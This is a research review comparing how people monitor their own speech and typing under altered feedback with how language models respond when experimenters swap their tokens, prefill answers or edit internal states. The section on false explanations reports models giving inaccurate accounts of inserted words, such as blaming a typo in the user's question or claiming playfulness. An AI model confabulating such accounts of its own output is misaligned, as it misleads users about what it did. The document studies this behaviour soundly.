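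Zarate and Zatorre found that trained singers could ignore a two-semitone shift that non-musicians could not help correcting. In their experiment, the shift began at least a second into the note, whereas in Keough's it was present from the start. Keough and colleagues conclude that training helps only when the shift begins after the singer has started the note. Even then, singers in a follow-up experiment had difficulty ignoring a shift of a quarter of a semitone.

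Ning also told speakers to ignore the shifts and classified only 2% of trials as showing no response, although some of the apparent responses may have been ordinary wavering.

Hain and colleagues (2000) asked speakers to move their pitch against a shift, to move it with the shift, or to ignore the shift. According to *Don't blame yourself* (Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues, 2022), the early part of the response often went against the instruction, but from about 300 ms after the shift the response almost always followed it. This fits the finding by Suchý and colleagues that awareness was linked to larger corrections only after about half a second. The early response seems to be automatic, and speakers seem to have at least partial control over what follows.

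These experiments show that people correct their voices involuntarily, but not that they do so unconsciously, because most of the speakers had been told to expect a change.

### Whose change was it?

A speaker who notices a change in her pitch also may not know where it came from. She may think that her own voice slipped, or that the equipment altered it. Franken and colleagues tested 60 speakers who didn't know that the experiment involved pitch shifts. The speakers held an "ay" 100 times while a computer shifted their pitch by 25 or 100 cents for 200 ms, up to three times per vowel. The experimenters then interviewed them, starting with open questions and gradually becoming more specific. Every speaker had noticed changes in pitch. Franken and colleagues called those who took the changes to be their own "self-blamers" and those who suspected the experimenters "other-blamers".

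The experimenters then told everyone that the shifts were artificial and repeated the task. The self-blamers now corrected less than before, but the other-blamers did not. Practice or boredom should have affected both groups, so the change in belief is the more likely explanation. But people's own beliefs determined which group they were in, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The self-blamers had also just learned that the sound in their headphones was altered, and may have tried harder to ignore it. A test that gave speakers one belief or the other at random would be more convincing.

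Speakers correct a change in their voice even when they believe it came from outside. In *Reflexive and volitional voice fundamental frequency responses* (Burnett, McCurdy and Bright, 2008), speakers triggered a one-semitone pitch shift by pressing a button, so they knew it was artificial, but they still responded to it. Their responses began sooner when the shift came immediately after the press than when it came after a random delay, but they were no smaller.

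Both main accounts of self-monitoring can explain an effect of the speaker's beliefs. On the comparator account, speakers who distrust the headphones may give less weight to any mismatch between the speech they expected and the speech they hear. On the inferential account, speakers who know about the equipment may consider it more likely from the start that what they hear comes from an outside source.

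An earlier experiment by the same group is harder for a simple comparator account to explain. In *Speaking with an alien voice* (Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues, 2020), speakers heard their voices raised by five semitones for a whole block of trials. They still compensated when the computer briefly shifted the pitch further up or down. On a simple comparator account, such a large mismatch should have led them to treat the voice as someone else's and stop correcting it. An inferential theorist would say that the voice still matched their speech in its timing and vowel, and that no one else was there to produce it. A comparator theorist could reply that the brain compares changes in pitch over time, so a constant difference doesn't matter.

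Franken and colleagues treated compensation in this experiment as an indirect measure of agency, the sense of being in control of one's voice. That assumes that correcting a voice is linked to experiencing it as one's own, which is still in question. If the early part of the response is automatic, speakers might correct a voice they don't experience as theirs.

### Measuring all three together

Correction, detection and attribution need to be measured separately. Suchý and colleagues recorded correction and detection on every trial, but asked only whether the sound in the earphones had changed, not who had changed it. Franken's interview recorded attribution only once for a whole block. A speaker might attribute a 25-cent shift to herself and a 100-cent shift to the equipment, and we couldn't see that difference from a single label for each person.

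In a more complete experiment, researchers would ask the speaker after every utterance whether the pitch had changed and, if so, whether she or the equipment had changed it. They would include trials without a shift, because her pitch will sometimes drift on its own and she will then be right to attribute the change to herself. They could then compare how she corrected shifts of the same size that she missed, attributed to herself or attributed to the equipment. They could apply the same approach to language models, which may also move away from an altered word without reporting it.

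Speakers who expect to be asked after every utterance whether they noticed a change will listen more closely for changes and may correct them differently. Researchers would therefore need to run some blocks without questions to see how much the asking alters the response.

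## Replacing a word someone has just said or typed

A speaker whose pitch has been shifted still hears the word she chose. If her headphones play a different word as she speaks, she hears herself say something she didn't mean. A comparator theorist would expect her to notice that it isn't the word she intended, while an inferential theorist would expect her to believe, at least sometimes, that she said it.

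In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested these predictions at Lund University in Sweden, using a method they call real-time speech exchange.

### Exchanging grey and green

The experiment began with 83 Swedish speakers, mostly students, but technical problems reduced the number to 78. They took a Stroop test, in which people see the names of colours in coloured letters and name the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey". The test had 250 words and took about ten minutes. The speakers answered wrongly about 2% of the time.

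Each speaker wore a headset built from ear defenders, which played her own voice back to her slightly louder than normal and 8 ms late. An experimenter in a hidden room next door recorded her saying "green" (*grön*) on one trial and waited for a later trial on which the right answer was "grey" (*grå*). When she began to say "grey", a voice trigger blocked the sound of her voice and played the recording of "green" instead. Each speaker had four such swaps, two in each direction. The inserted word was always the one spelled out on the screen, so she could plausibly have said it by mistake.

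After each exchange, the test stopped and the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen. The question also appeared after four unaltered words, and speakers then repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time. After the test, an experimenter asked speakers whether they had noticed anything strange, then told them about the exchanges and asked whether they had noticed those.

Lind and colleagues graded detections by how certain the speaker was. They counted a detection as certain if she described hearing false feedback, uncertain if she suspected something but couldn't identify it, and possible if she was vaguely confused about the word or if she waited until she heard how the experiment worked to say she had noticed something odd.

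The experimenters had planned to focus on exchanges in which the inserted word began within 5 to 20 ms of the spoken one, because a larger mismatch might reveal the exchange. Speakers detected 32% of these well-timed exchanges, counting all three grades, and were certain about only 4%. When the timing was worse, they detected 56% and were certain about 24%.

Speakers missed 91 exchanges in the main analysis, and usually took the inserted word for their own.

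| Response to a missed exchange | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with the inserted word | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected herself, as in "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gave the right answer, but said in the interview that she was correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Unclear | 14 | 15.4% |

Speakers accepted the inserted word on 77 of the 91 trials that weren't unclear, or 85%. But the 27 trials in the third row depend on what speakers remembered in the interview, several minutes after the exchange, and the detection rate also depends on the interview. Every speaker heard exchanged words, so nobody knows how many people would have reported something strange if nothing had been altered.

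### From missed exchanges to the inferential account

Lind and colleagues take these results as evidence for the inferential account. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a comparator account, a speaker has settled what she means before she speaks, and checks what she hears against it.
2. These speakers had settled on the right word. The task determined what it was, and they said it aloud.
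3. The inserted word meant something else, so the check should have failed and told the speaker that the word wasn't hers.
4. Speakers missed about two thirds of the well-timed exchanges, and accepted most of the words they missed as their own.
5. Something other than this check must therefore have determined what they believed they had said, and the likeliest candidate is what they heard.

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) develop the theory in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that several possible wordings compete while a person speaks, so she often learns exactly what she is saying as she says it.

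The third premise is the weakest because it treats noticing a wrong word and disowning it as the same thing. On 42 of the 91 missed trials, speakers noticed that "green" was wrong and corrected it, as Levelt's perceptual loop predicts. They thought the mistake was their own because they had no reason to suspect the headphones.

Those 42 trials therefore count against the narrower claim, made by some efference-copy theories, that a mismatch marks a sound as someone else's, but not against the idea that speakers compare what they hear with what they intended. Lind and colleagues could reply that speakers checked the word against the colour they had just seen, not against an intention. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the colour on the screen determined what speakers intended to say.

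The 35 trials on which speakers answered with the inserted word fit the inferential account better. But a comparator theorist could say that the comparison failed on those trials, or that the speaker gave it too little weight.

The inferential account also needs more specific predictions. It allows for people rejecting some of the words they hear. If someone named a picture of a cat and heard herself say "mat", Lind and colleagues would expect her to reject the word because it makes no sense as an answer. But if speakers weigh several kinds of evidence, the account can explain almost any detection rate unless its supporters specify the weights beforehand.

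### Which trials to count

In 2015, speech scientists at University College London argued in a critique of the experiment that speakers had detected about 73% of the exchanges. If so, speakers must usually have had some awareness of what they had really said, and hearing was unlikely to be their main way of finding out.

The disagreement is mostly about which trials to include. The experimenters planned 312 exchanges. They abandoned 16 because they had no suitable recording and discarded 12 because the speaker gave a wrong answer, which left 284. They then removed the 129 that came after a speaker's first detection, because a speaker who had caught one exchange knew to look for more and could check each word against her memory of the screen. The main analysis covered the remaining 155 exchanges, of which 92 were well timed.

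The table shows how the detection rate changes with the choice of trials. The counts follow from the published figures.

| Exchanges counted | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Well timed, up to the first detection | 29 of 92 | 32% |
| Each speaker's first exchange only | not given | 38% |
| All, up to the first detection | 64 of 155 | 41% |
| All, assuming speakers detected every exchange after their first detection | 193 of 284 | 68% |
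| All, counting every exchange as detected unless the speaker clearly accepted the word | 207 of 284 | 73% |

The critics did not explain how they reached 73%, but the last row gives the same figure. If they calculated it the same way, they counted the 14 unclear responses as detections, along with all 129 exchanges that came after a first detection.

The Lund researchers replied that they wanted to know how people monitor themselves in everyday speech, not how well they can do it when looking for errors. That is a good reason for leaving out the trials after a speaker's first detection, but it can bias the result. Suppose five speakers detect every exchange and five detect none, with four exchanges each. The true detection rate is 50%. If the analysis stops at each speaker's first detection, the good detectors contribute one trial each and the poor ones contribute four each, so the rate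 falls to 5 in 25, or 20%.

Counting only each speaker's first exchange avoids this problem, because every speaker contributes one trial and none has been alerted. The researchers reported in their reply that speakers noticed 38% of these first exchanges. This is close to the 41% for all trials up to the first detection, so the bias was probably small. It is also the best single estimate of how often an unsuspecting speaker notices, although many of the first exchanges were badly timed.

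These rates are per exchange, and the rates per speaker are different. The analysis stopped at each speaker's first detection, so the 64 detections came from 64 different people, or 82% of the 78 speakers. Lind and colleagues also report that 61.5% of speakers missed at least one exchange.

### The voice and the task

The London group also objected that the experiment had no condition in which speakers heard another person's voice. The recording didn't sound exactly as a speaker's own voice sounds to her while she talks, and she could still feel her mouth saying the other word. Perhaps the recording only distracted her. People sometimes confuse speech they are trying to ignore with speech they are attending to, so a stranger saying "green" at the same moment might have had the same effect.

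The Lund researchers replied that they did not need to separate the two cases. They concluded only that speakers use any voice that is plausible enough in context to help work out what they said. This preserves the inferential account, but it leaves open whether the word had to be in the speaker's own voice.

In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) played a stranger's voice to people as they spoke. The speakers heard it as a modified version of their own voice, but only while it matched what they were saying. Lind's speakers, by contrast, accepted a wrong word when they heard it in their own voice. Nobody seems to have combined the two changes by exchanging *grå* and *grön* in a stranger's voice with the same timing as Lind.

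The critics' remaining objection was that the Stroop test itself takes effort, because reading the word interferes with naming the colour and speakers have to suppress the wrong answer. People correct fewer of their own errors when they do two tasks at once, so the speakers may have missed exchanges because they had little attention left for monitoring. On this view, the results show how monitoring fails under load rather than how it normally works.

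The Lund researchers thought the test made monitoring unusually easy because each trial had one correct answer, and speakers had just seen it and had a long record of getting it right. In conversation, speakers have no such standard to check their words against. Both positions are reasonable, and only a different task could settle the matter. An experimenter could, for example, ask people to name any colour they liked, so that neither the word they said nor its replacement would be an error. The experimenter would have to guess each answer in advance, though, and would lose many trials to wrong guesses.

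### Later work on speech

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the word exchange. *Semantic Self-monitoring in Speech* (Lind, 2014) describes the closest experiment, a second one with the same equipment. This time the speakers knew that their words would sometimes be exchanged, and had to stop talking as soon as it happened. More than half of their interruptions came within 350 ms, and a few within 100 ms.

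Lind used this result against Levelt's argument that speakers break off some errors too early to have heard them. Researchers had put the minimum time for hearing an error and stopping at 350 ms. But speakers in this experiment often stopped sooner than that after errors that existed only in their headphones.

The result also helps explain the first experiment. People can catch exchanged words quickly when told to, so they must have something to compare the words with. Because they were reading aloud, they may have used the printed text rather than what they intended to say. Still, an unwarned speaker who misses an exchange may well have had the information to catch it.

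Other researchers have altered the voice and kept the words. In questionnaires given by Franken and colleagues, speakers who had heard their voices raised by five semitones rated the high voice as less like their own and felt less in control of it. In *I Hear My Voice; Therefore I Spoke*, 29 adults judged the time between an action and the voice that followed it to be shorter when the voice was their own than when its pitch had been distorted. Psychologists often treat this shortening as an indirect sign that people feel they caused an event. The voice that speakers hear therefore seems to affect their sense of having spoken, even if it doesn't fully determine it.

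### Errors inserted into typing

Typing makes it easier to separate what people register from what they report. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump of Vanderbilt University published the best-known experiments in 2010. According to Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, they recruited people who could type more than 40 words a minute using all their fingers. As the participants typed, a program inserted common typing errors, such as "swaet" or "swet" for "sweat", into about 6% of the words on the screen. It also silently corrected about 45% of the typists' own errors.

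Logan and Crump timed the keystrokes, because skilled typists slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key, and also asked the typists about their errors. In one version, 24 people typed 600 words and said after each whether they had typed it correctly. They said they had mistyped about 70% of the words with inserted errors and had correctly typed about 90% of the words whose errors had been corrected, as National Geographic reported in *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*.

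The typists slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen showed the word spelled correctly, and they did not slow down after errors that the program had inserted. Logan and Crump explain this with two loops. An inner loop controls the keystrokes and checks them by feel, largely without awareness. An outer loop checks the words on the screen, and typists rely on it when they say whether they made a mistake.

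This experiment separates self-monitoring from sensitivity to odd text more clearly than the word exchange does, because it both inserts errors the typist did not make and corrects errors she did make. She slowed after her own errors and not after the inserted ones, so the slowing was a response to what she had done rather than to odd text. Her spoken judgements, however, mostly matched what appeared on the screen.

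The blame rate calls for some caution because the typists had to say whether they had typed a word correctly, which left little room to blame the computer. Someone who sees "swet" on her screen and doesn't know that a program is interfering has good reason to think she mistyped. The typists may therefore have inferred that they made the error without any particular feeling of having made it. The same caution applies to the answers to "What did you say?" in the speech experiment.

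Later work on ordinary typing also suggests that typists can act on errors they aren't aware of. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) analysed nearly 15,000 errors by 145 people who typed single words from dictation, and found evidence that they repaired some errors without being aware of doing so. Researchers had generally thought that repair required conscious control.

Typing is closer than speech to what a language model does. The output consists of separate symbols, and an experimenter can replace one exactly, without matching a voice or timing a recording to within a few milliseconds. The letters look the same whoever typed them, and they stay on the screen, where the typist can reread them. The main difference is that a typist can also feel which keys she pressed.

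The typing experiments were limited by their use of misspellings, which any reader would notice. The Stroop experiment avoided this problem because *grå* and *grön* are both ordinary words. Lind and colleagues suggested adapting their method to an online chat. An experimenter could replace one sensible word with another as a person typed, time her keystrokes and ask her what she had written.

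## Where a language model's output can be altered, and what the model could compare it with

All of a language model's text passes through the program that runs it, so an experimenter can easily do to a model what Lind and colleagues suggested doing to people in an online chat. She can also change things that speech scientists can't access, such as the model's written reasoning and the internal states that produce each word.

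### Places to intervene

The smallest change is to swap a single token during generation. In Cetoli's test, a program did this at every "the" in answers of up to 256 tokens. A swap leaves everything before it intact, including the question, the words already written and the probabilities from which the sampler drew the original token. A single swap resembles the exchange of "grey" and "green" at Lund, and is even closer to the errors that Logan and Crump inserted into typing. Replacing every "the" is more like a sustained shift of a vowel. But the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, so any adaptation would have to come from the altered text building up in its context.

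A prefill alters the opening of the answer. G. and Lindsey asked models to think of a food and explain why they found it interesting, then began the answer for them with "Haggis is". The question and the states the model computed from it are unchanged, but the model has not yet written anything itself. Speech research has no close equivalent. A speaker would have to hear her own voice begin a sentence before she opened her mouth, and even then she could feel that her tongue and jaw hadn't moved.

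Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. An experimenter can change one step and let the model continue, leaving the question and the earlier steps untouched. Nobody can do the equivalent in a person, which would be to alter her inner speech.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this method to test whether a model's written reasoning influenced its answer, rather than whether the model noticed a change. They collected reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake. In one example, the original reasoning took 24% of 30% and reached the right answer, 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

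Averaged over the different positions of the mistake, the final answer changed roughly 52% of the time on algebra problems and 7% of the time on easy science questions. When the answer didn't change, the model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have caught the mistake and repaired it. On the easy science questions, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning, so it probably didn't rely on the reasoning much. But Lanham and colleagues' measure can't separate the two explanations, so a study of detection would have to look at what the model wrote after the mistake.

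An experimenter can also rewrite one of the model's earlier answers in the conversation, leave the user's messages unchanged, and let the model write its next reply as usual. This is like playing a speaker a doctored recording of what she said a minute ago. It isn't altered feedback in the strict sense, because the model had already finished the answer. The speaker could compare the recording with her memory of speaking, but the model has no such memory once the program has recomputed its states from the edited word onwards. It can compare the edited answer only with its states for the text before the edit, which may indicate what it was likely to write.

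The last option is to edit the model's internal states and leave the text unchanged. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes an experiment on models that kept a running count of the items in a sequence. The experimenters replaced the states at the last 8 to 12 items with states from another sequence. gpt-oss-20b then continued from exactly the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 test cases, and the larger gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18. In speech, this would mean changing what a speaker intended without changing what she hears. Researchers have also used such edits to study what models rely on when they say who wrote a text.

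### Writing a text and reading it back

Most language models are transformers, networks in which the internal states at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, regardless of how those tokens got there. In an example from a blog post by kindgracekind, Claude has written "You're absolutely" and the sampler draws "right", but an experimenter replaces it with "wrong". The network then processes "wrong" using its cached states for "You're absolutely".

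If someone had instead typed all three words into the assistant's turn beforehand, the network would have computed the same states for "You're absolutely" and for "wrong". In neither case does "right" enter the network. A live swap therefore gives the model no information that a prefill of the same text would not, provided the whole context matches, including the markers that show whose turn it is.

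Engineers rely on the same fact when they save a model's cached states and reuse them later. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that continuing from saved states gives the same tokens as processing the whole text again, if the sampler is greedy and the hardware always computes the same result. The saved states must come from the beginning of the same text, because a passage's states depend on what came before it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the cached entries can be rebuilt, bit for bit, from the network's other internal states. This held for every model tested that used full attention, in which each token can draw on all the earlier ones. The cache therefore holds no separate record that the model wrote the text.

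In practice, the match is not quite perfect because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached generation with recomputing the whole text at every step in three models solving maths problems. With 16-bit numbers, the two methods always produced different text, even under greedy decoding. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the discrepancy shrank by more than eight orders of magnitude and no tokens changed. A rounding error can change a token only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but after one change the rest of the text can diverge.

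Chodavarapu and Xu found that these errors were systematic, so they could in principle leave a trace of how a passage was produced. Some evidence suggests that models can't detect differences this small. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report which of their "experts" had processed a given word. Experts are specialized subnetworks that each handle only some tokens. When rounding alone decided between two experts, the trained models could name one of the two, but could only guess which of them the network had used.

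People's brain responses and their ability to notice pitch shifts both differ between speaking and listening. A transformer can't show such a difference between writing a text and reading it back in the same context. It might still monitor itself, but it would have to compare the text with what it was likely to write, because it has no memory of having written it.

### The missing random number

*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampler as a function with two inputs, the model's probabilities and a random number *r* between 0 and 1. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a simple sampler could choose "Canberra" if *r* is below 0.90, "Sydney" if *r* is from 0.90 to 0.98, and "a" if *r* is above 0.98. When *r* is 0.93, the model writes "Sydney", but the network never receives *r*.

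If *r* is 0.35, the sampler draws "Canberra". If an experimenter then replaces it with "Sydney", the model is in the same state as if *r* had been 0.93 and the sampler had drawn "Sydney" itself. The model can therefore have evidence that a token was unlikely, but never proof that someone swapped it, and a swap to a likely token may leave almost no evidence. An efference copy in a speaker's brain comes from the command the brain actually sent, whereas the nearest equivalent in a language model is a set of probabilities for the tokens the sampler might have drawn.

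### Probabilities and plans

Those probabilities are still useful as a prediction. In kindgracekind's example, the states at "absolutely" contain much of the computation that made "right" likely. When the network processes "wrong", its later layers can look up those earlier states and could detect the conflict. The cache leaves out some of what the network computed at "absolutely", including the final probabilities. The post also describes a way to catch an insertion without this comparison. If a polished answer suddenly continued with "wrong abt evrything u have said", the change of style alone would suggest a second writer, just as it would if both writers were human strangers.

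There is evidence that models have access to their earlier predictions. G. and Lindsey found internal representations of how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted. Geiping trained models to answer questions about their predictions at a given word, such as which token they had ranked highest apart from the one that followed, or how high the entropy was. The models learned to answer most types of question. Training changed their internal predictions, and their answers mostly tracked the new values, so they hadn't just memorized the old ones. They may still have worked out some answers from the text. They also needed training to answer these questions, so their success doesn't show that models without it use this information.

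A stored plan could also serve as a prediction, and it can extend beyond the next token. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as a request to think of a food. In all eight cases, the post-trained model's answers covered a narrower range of topics than those of its pretrained version. Predictable choices don't prove that a model has stored a plan, but other research that G. and Lindsey cite also suggests that models store plans. In one study, Claude chose the rhyming word at the end of a line of poetry before it wrote the words before it. In another, the internal states at the prompt already contained information about the coming answer, such as its length.

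A swap can conflict with the model's probabilities but not with its plan. If a model is about to write "large" and an experimenter substitutes "sizeable", the word may be surprising, but the answer can still express the planned meaning. The opposite can happen when a model is likely to write about pizza and the experimenter starts its answer with "Haggis is". After the first word or two, each token may be quite predictable, but the topic is still wrong. A plan is therefore the closest thing a language model has to the intended message in Levelt's perceptual loop. The plan still depends only on the text, because the model computes it while processing the question, regardless of who then writes the answer.

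### When writing and reading come apart

Editing the internal states breaks the equivalence, because the states no longer follow from the text. An experimenter can also break it by accident if she replaces an earlier word without recomputing the cache. The model might then seem to remember what it originally wrote, and the experiment would overstate its ability to detect changes.

Hidden reasoning causes a different problem, because once it is removed, the model's own answer may resemble text from another source. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes a conversation in which the questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next but the reasoning does not. Suppose a model works out in its reasoning that 17 × 23 is 391 and then answers "391". It gives that number a probability close to 1 as it writes the answer. On the next turn, it processes "391" straight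 after the question, without the reasoning, and might give it a much lower probability. An experimenter who edits earlier answers therefore needs to know how improbable the unedited ones have become.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models can use reasoning from earlier turns if the developer sends it back. Each block of reasoning is tied to everything before it, so editing an earlier turn may make the later reasoning unusable. According to Anthropic's support site, this applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two laboratories running the same test on Opus 5.5 could therefore be working under different rules.

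The equivalence also holds only for the network. A system whose sampler logged each token it drew could find every swap by comparing the log with the text. If a commercial product reported that someone had altered its output, researchers would need to find out whether the model or the surrounding software had detected the change.

### Speech models that hear themselves

In a spoken assistant, the text the model writes and the speech the user hears can differ even when no experimenter alters either. The model often writes text faster than a speech synthesizer can say it, so when a user interrupts, the model may have written several sentences that nobody has heard.

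In *What Did I Just Say?*, Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) told three commercial speech systems to count from 1 to 30, interrupted them and asked what number they had reached. None answered reliably. Doubao-Realtime often gave a number far ahead of the last one it had spoken, and sometimes answered 30 long before reaching it. GPT-Realtime-2.1 made large errors when interrupted early but did better later in the count. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live-Preview was the most accurate but made occasional mistakes.

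Zhou and colleagues then built a model with a separate channel for its own voice. Every 40 ms, it received the user's speech, its own text and the part of its own speech that had been played to the user. They compared it with a version that had the same training but no channel for played speech. The test covered counting, the alphabet, weekdays, spelling and similar sequences, with questions such as which item came last or how many were left. The extra channel raised accuracy from 7.8% to 73.0%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 43.8%, though it hadn't had the same training on such sequences.

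But the channel made the model worse at conversation in a separate test. The model responded to 60% of interruptions, compared with 83% without the channel. After a listener's "mm-hm", it carried on speaking 72% of the time, compared with 93% without the channel.

The improvement shows that the model used information that its text did not contain. But the played speech was always the model's own and unaltered, so the model may have used it only to track its progress, without comparing it with what it had meant to say. An experimenter could test this by altering the speech, for example by playing "eight" when the model had written "seven", and then asking the model what number it had reached.

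### Agents with a corrupted echo

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* reports such a test on agents far simpler than language models. Each agent is a small neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next and learns from rewards, starting with no human language. Two agents play a game of ten steps. Each has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the first step, and it needs to know both its own state and its partner's to choose the right actions. At every step it can send one of six tokens or stay silent. In the echo experiments, speaking slightly reduces an agent's reward, and at the next step the agent receives an echo of its own message. A random token replaces the echo with a probability of 25%.

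Four groups of agents learned with different kinds of feedback. After training, the experimenters forced a mismatch between an agent's message and its echo, and measured how much more likely the agent became to speak at the next step. They separately changed the partner's message to see whether any odd token would have the same effect.

| Feedback during training | Runs | Own message changed | Partner's message changed |
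|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of own message | 10 | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| None | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own message from another episode (yoked) | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | 5 | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The yoked agents communicated about as well as the others but learned to ignore the feedback line. Changing the token on that line altered their memory only 2.8% as much as changing the partner's message did. So realistic tokens on the line do not produce the response unless they give feedback on the message the agent has just sent.

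The agents with unlabelled messages provide the strongest evidence of self-monitoring. Their input didn't show which message was their own, yet they responded much more to a change in their own message than to one in their partner's. They must therefore have used information in their memory about the intended message. A simple classifier could read the intended token from an echo-trained agent's memory every time. It identified the token actually sent only about 75% of the time, because any corruption happens after the agent has computed its memory for that step.

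The agents also responded more when a correction would be useful. A forced mismatch at step 1 made them 36 percentage points more likely to speak, but at step 3, when their partners usually already knew their state, the increase was less than 3 points. In another version, an agent's private state sometimes changed during the game. When it had changed, the agent responded to a mismatch by sending the token for its new state instead of repeating its old message. The strength of the response varied widely between pairs. Under ordinary random corruption, three of the ten echo-trained pairs often sent a new message after a corrupted one, five did so about a tenth of the time, and two hardly ever did.

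These agents could ignore their echo without much harm, and those that never had one communicated almost as well. A language model can't ignore a swapped token, because it has to continue the text from there. It may detect a mismatch and still write a continuation that fits the swapped token, so its next few words alone can't show whether it detected the mismatch.

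## What an altered word does to a model's next predictions

Experimenters may learn more from the probabilities a model gives the words after a swap than from the words themselves. If the model continues with an ordinary sentence but gives each word a lower probability than it would have without the swap, then the swap has affected the model in a way that no reader of the text could see. Experimenters can measure this effect without asking the model anything, so they don't suggest to it that someone may have tampered with its output.

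### Replacing every "the"

Cetoli's Sleight of Word benchmark, from August 2026, measures both what a model writes and how its probabilities change. It uses 100 easy factual questions, such as the capital of Australia or the number of days in a week. While the model answers, a program replaces every "the" with the same unrelated word.

Cetoli paired each question with 101 substitutes. A hundred were names of everyday objects, such as "scarf", "canoe" and "rowboat", and the other was "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. This came to 10,100 trials for each of 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between about 2 billion and 72 billion parameters and came from eight families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

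To measure the effect on the probabilities, Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the inserted word. The baseline was the average surprisal of the model's whole answer to the same question without swaps. The models decoded greedily, so a rise in surprisal means the model had become less sure of its first choice.

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, so the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the chosen token fell by about 6% to 42%. Entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.92 nats.

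Three language models then labeled each reply. Each model could apply any combination of four labels, and a label counted if at least two models applied it.

| Label | What the reply does | Share of replies, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed | Becomes incoherent or repetitive, or fixates on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Corrected | Still gives the right answer | 12–48% |
| Flagged | Remarks that a word is odd or out of place | 1–46% |
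| Switch aware | States that someone or something substituted a word | 0–1.3% |

Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned a substitution.

In some of the published replies labeled "corrected", the right answer came before the first swap, so the label doesn't mean that the model corrected anything. The "derailed" label may overstate the disruption, because the judges read replies that still contained the inserted words. A text with "scarf" in place of every "the" looks incoherent even if the model otherwise continues normally. At least 24% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies must have been labeled both "corrected" and "derailed".

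Models with a larger rise in surprisal didn't flag the odd word more often. Across the 19 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.2 between the rise in surprisal and how often a model flagged the word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but flagged the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B flagged it in 46% with a rise of 0.18 nats. Larger models didn't reliably flag the word more often either.

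Cetoli included "Mandela effect" as a hint, to see whether a phrase about false memory would help models recognise the tampering. The phrase raised flagging from 16% to 22% and derailment from 78% to 89%, but the share of replies that mentioned a substitution stayed at zero. The effect on flagging varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-14B flagged the phrase in 78% of replies, compared with 46% for the everyday objects, while Qwen2.5-72B flagged it in 10%, compared with 45%. The phrase seems to have acted as another odd insertion rather than as a hint.

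### False explanations

When a model did comment on the inserted word, it usually gave an innocent explanation. In one trial, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered that a week has seven days and then started another sentence with "the", which the program changed to "rowboat". The model continued, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" In other trials, Gemma 3 27B said it had used "scarf" to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B, whose answer about the English alphabet contained "doormat", attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

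These replies resemble those of the speakers at Lund who heard themselves say "green" and corrected it as their own mistake. The same caution applies, because neither the speakers nor the models had any reason to suspect tampering. The models' replies also have a simpler explanation. In the text models are trained on, an apology after an odd word nearly always follows the writer's own slip, so a model could produce the apology just by continuing the text, without using anything it had computed about its own intentions. The rowboat reply fits this explanation, since the model had just written "the" and so can't have been about to write "That's all!".

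Some of the rare replies that mention a substitution misidentify what happened. Qwen2.5-14B wrote that "cello" had replaced another word, but placed the replacement in the user's question. Qwen2.5-72B treated "hammock" as a typo in its list of weekdays and wrote that "Sunday" should replace it. The judges counted both replies as switch aware, so the true rate is probably lower than the published one.

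### Problems with the benchmark

Replacing every "the" with an odd word such as "scarf" makes it hard to tell what a model is reacting to. After several swaps, the context contains repeated copies of the odd word and whatever the model wrote in response. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own past errors in the context lead to further errors, and that models did better on a long task when they could use only their most recent turns. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) suggests that a few repetitions in a text can trigger a mechanism that copies patterns from the context. Either effect could disrupt a reply by the sixth swap, even if the model isn't tracking its own output. Models that write longer answers also tend to receive more swaps, which makes it harder to compare models. Swapping only one word per answer would avoid most of these problems.

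Cetoli's baseline is the average surprisal over a whole answer, which may also inflate the measured rise. A noun often follows "the", and nouns tend to be harder to predict than many other words, so surprisal may be above average just after "the" even when the word is left unaltered. This difference could account for all of the smallest rise, 0.06 nats. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough comparison would use eight tokens generated from the unaltered text at each swap.

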